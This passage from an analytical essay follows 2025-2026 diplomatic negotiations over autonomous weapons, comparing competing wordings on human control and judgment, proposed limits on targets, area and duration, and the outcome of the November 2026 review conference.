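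Several supporters of the phrase were nevertheless close to the American view of when people exercise control. Germany expected people to exercise it mostly before a weapon selects its target. France said they exercise it through programming, rules of engagement and mission limits, but added that some situations call for more direct control, such as deactivating the weapon where feasible. Both governments were closer to the United States on this question than to campaigners such as Human Rights Watch, which used the same phrase but wanted control "at the time of attack, not long before".

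In the December draft, human judgment and control was "needed to ensure" that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. At the next session, in March 2026, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations objected that the US wording was too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law. The Lieber Institute reports the same US proposal, but both accounts are secondhand and the institute's may derive from Varella's.

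An investigator would look for different things under the two phrases. Good faith and care concern how the commander behaved, mostly before launch. Control also concerns whether anyone could limit what the weapon did afterwards. A commander might study the district carefully and launch at noon, but have no way to affect the weapon by evening. That commander has shown judgment and care, but has no control beyond the limits programmed into the weapon.

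By late August the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Britain welcomed this order because, in its view, states put measures of control in place while people exercise judgment. In "human judgment and control", a reader naturally takes both to be human, whereas in the new phrase "human" describes only judgment. A government that refuses the words "human control" can therefore accept it, and the United States didn't block the final report, which the group adopted by consensus. Human Rights Watch still describes the report as affirming "human control and judgment". Governments can continue to read the phrase either way until they have to apply the text to a particular weapon.

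Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

Some of the text around the phrase was removed in the last week. During that week, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. The group later reported that the final version no longer referred to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that it now covered only IHL instead of all international law. The chair described the scope a little more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include some human rights law.

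Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes, but doesn't say which government sought each deletion. The Express Tribune (2026) reported a similar accusation from Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups. The deletions fit poorly with the American argument, which relies on people exercising judgment in design and on weapons behaving as people expect. If nobody can predict how a weapon will behave, it is hard to describe its strikes as carrying out earlier decisions. The chair's account reduces this problem somewhat, since he said the report still requires that people can understand the weapons' anticipated effects in different circumstances.

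### Limits on targets, place and time

Limits should be easier to agree on, because the United States says it wants specific measures instead of a general standard. In May 2025, Russia too listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale as indirect ways of exercising control, though it wanted each state to choose its own methods.

The December 2025 draft called on states to take fairly concrete measures. They should restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", keep the weapons inside a defined perimeter, use them only against military objects, and make sure that people can deactivate them in time or that the weapons disable themselves. A weapon also shouldn't be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, including through learning during the mission. This measure would rule out the agent that revises its own targeting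 criteria in flight.

But the draft introduced all these measures with "should". It also gave no figures, so a commander could comply with the limit on duration by setting it at three days.

A cap on the number of strikes would not lower the share that hit the wrong vehicle if the matches came in random order. In the invented search, where that share is about half, a cap of four strikes would still leave about two wrong ones. It would roughly halve the wrong strikes, but also the right ones. Area limits would lower the share of errors if they removed more lorries than radars.

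In the summer of 2026, governments argued mostly about how firmly to word the measures. Turkey objected to a general shift from "should" to "must". It also wanted to keep the words "while active in an operational context" in one measure, because it feared a broader version would hamper weapons that have to finish a mission or defend themselves under jamming.

The limits seem to have survived in some form. They aren't among the deletions that Human Rights Watch listed, and the chair said the final report specifies how people exercise control and judgment. The Red Cross wants any treaty to go further. ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature. An enemy air-defense radar would qualify, but a civilian truck borrowed by an army to carry shells would not, because only its use makes it a military objective.

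### One search for radars under each wording

The competing phrases would have different consequences for a commander who wants to send a loitering munition to search a district for radars.

| Wording | Who backed it | What the commander could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| "Good faith human judgement and care" | United States, March 2026 | Search the whole district all day after an honest and careful assessment, with no limits beyond those of existing law |
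| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with the December 2025 measures | Britain, Brazil, Germany and others backed the phrase | Search a set area for a set time, with a cap on strikes and a way to end the search, but choose all the figures |
| Control "at the time of attack" | Human Rights Watch | Search, but strike only after a person has judged the particular radar and its surroundings |
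| "Control and human judgment" | Consensus, September 2026 | Probably the same limited search, though governments may disagree about how binding the limits are |

Only the Human Rights Watch standard would clearly prohibit the weapon from striking a radar that nobody has looked at. The other standards would allow the strike, but they differ on how much a commander must do to make a bad strike unlikely.

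A less noticed clause in the December draft could also have stopped it. The clause called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular of the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari tests it on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack. For the Harpy, people decide beforehand that active hostile radars are military objectives, load a library of signals, and set the confidence required for a match. The weapon gathers the information, assesses the match and picks out the individual radar.

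Nobody can finish verifying the target at launch, because the weapon has not yet selected a particular target. If a human had to make every legal assessment, no weapon that selects its own targets could comply. Sari therefore reads the clause as requiring a human to be accountable for the assessment, but not to perform every part of it.

That reading would let the American commander launch the search, but it undermines the American explanation of why the search is lawful. In the American account, a person completes the legal judgment in advance and the weapon applies a physical test, whereas in Sari's the weapon performs part of the commander's legal duty after launch, and some of that work involves both law and fact. He doubts that current machines can weigh proportionality, so one of his remedies is a weapon that breaks off its attack whenever a strike would raise a question it can't handle.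 Such a weapon would spare the market, but it would also have to spare a radar beside an empty barn, because expected damage to civilian property requires a proportionality assessment too.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's members were due to hold a review conference in November. The September report recommended that they endorse the agreed elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument, and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

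Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Varella reported that more than 40 states favored negotiating on the basis of the chair's draft at the start of the March session, and more than 70 did by the end of that week. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 treaty members among the supporters. By early September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states as supporting negotiations on legally binding rules, including 70 of the treaty's 128 members, or about 55%. But some of the joint statements behind these numbers asked only for negotiations on "an instrument".

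Russia opposed new rules without relying on the American argument. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate called human control important for complying with IHL, but saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions and wanted states to choose their own forms of control. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. As Russia did, a government can accept the phrase "human control" and still oppose any rule that would require such control. Even if the United States had accepted the phrase, the treaty's members might have been no closer to binding rules.

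Jurist reported that in November the members gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Russia and the United States oppose binding rules, and either can still block them because the members decide by consensus.

Governments that say the agreed elements only restate existing law have trouble explaining why those elements shouldn't be binding. In September, Turkey said both that the text adds no obligations and that it shouldn't become the basis for a treaty. If the text adds no obligations, a treaty based on it would add little burden. A government might still worry that a court would later find new duties in words like "control", but that worry makes sense only if those words can mean more than they do under existing law. Until the group finishes, each government decides for itself how long a weapon may search for a radar,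 and the Pentagon's directive sets no maximum.
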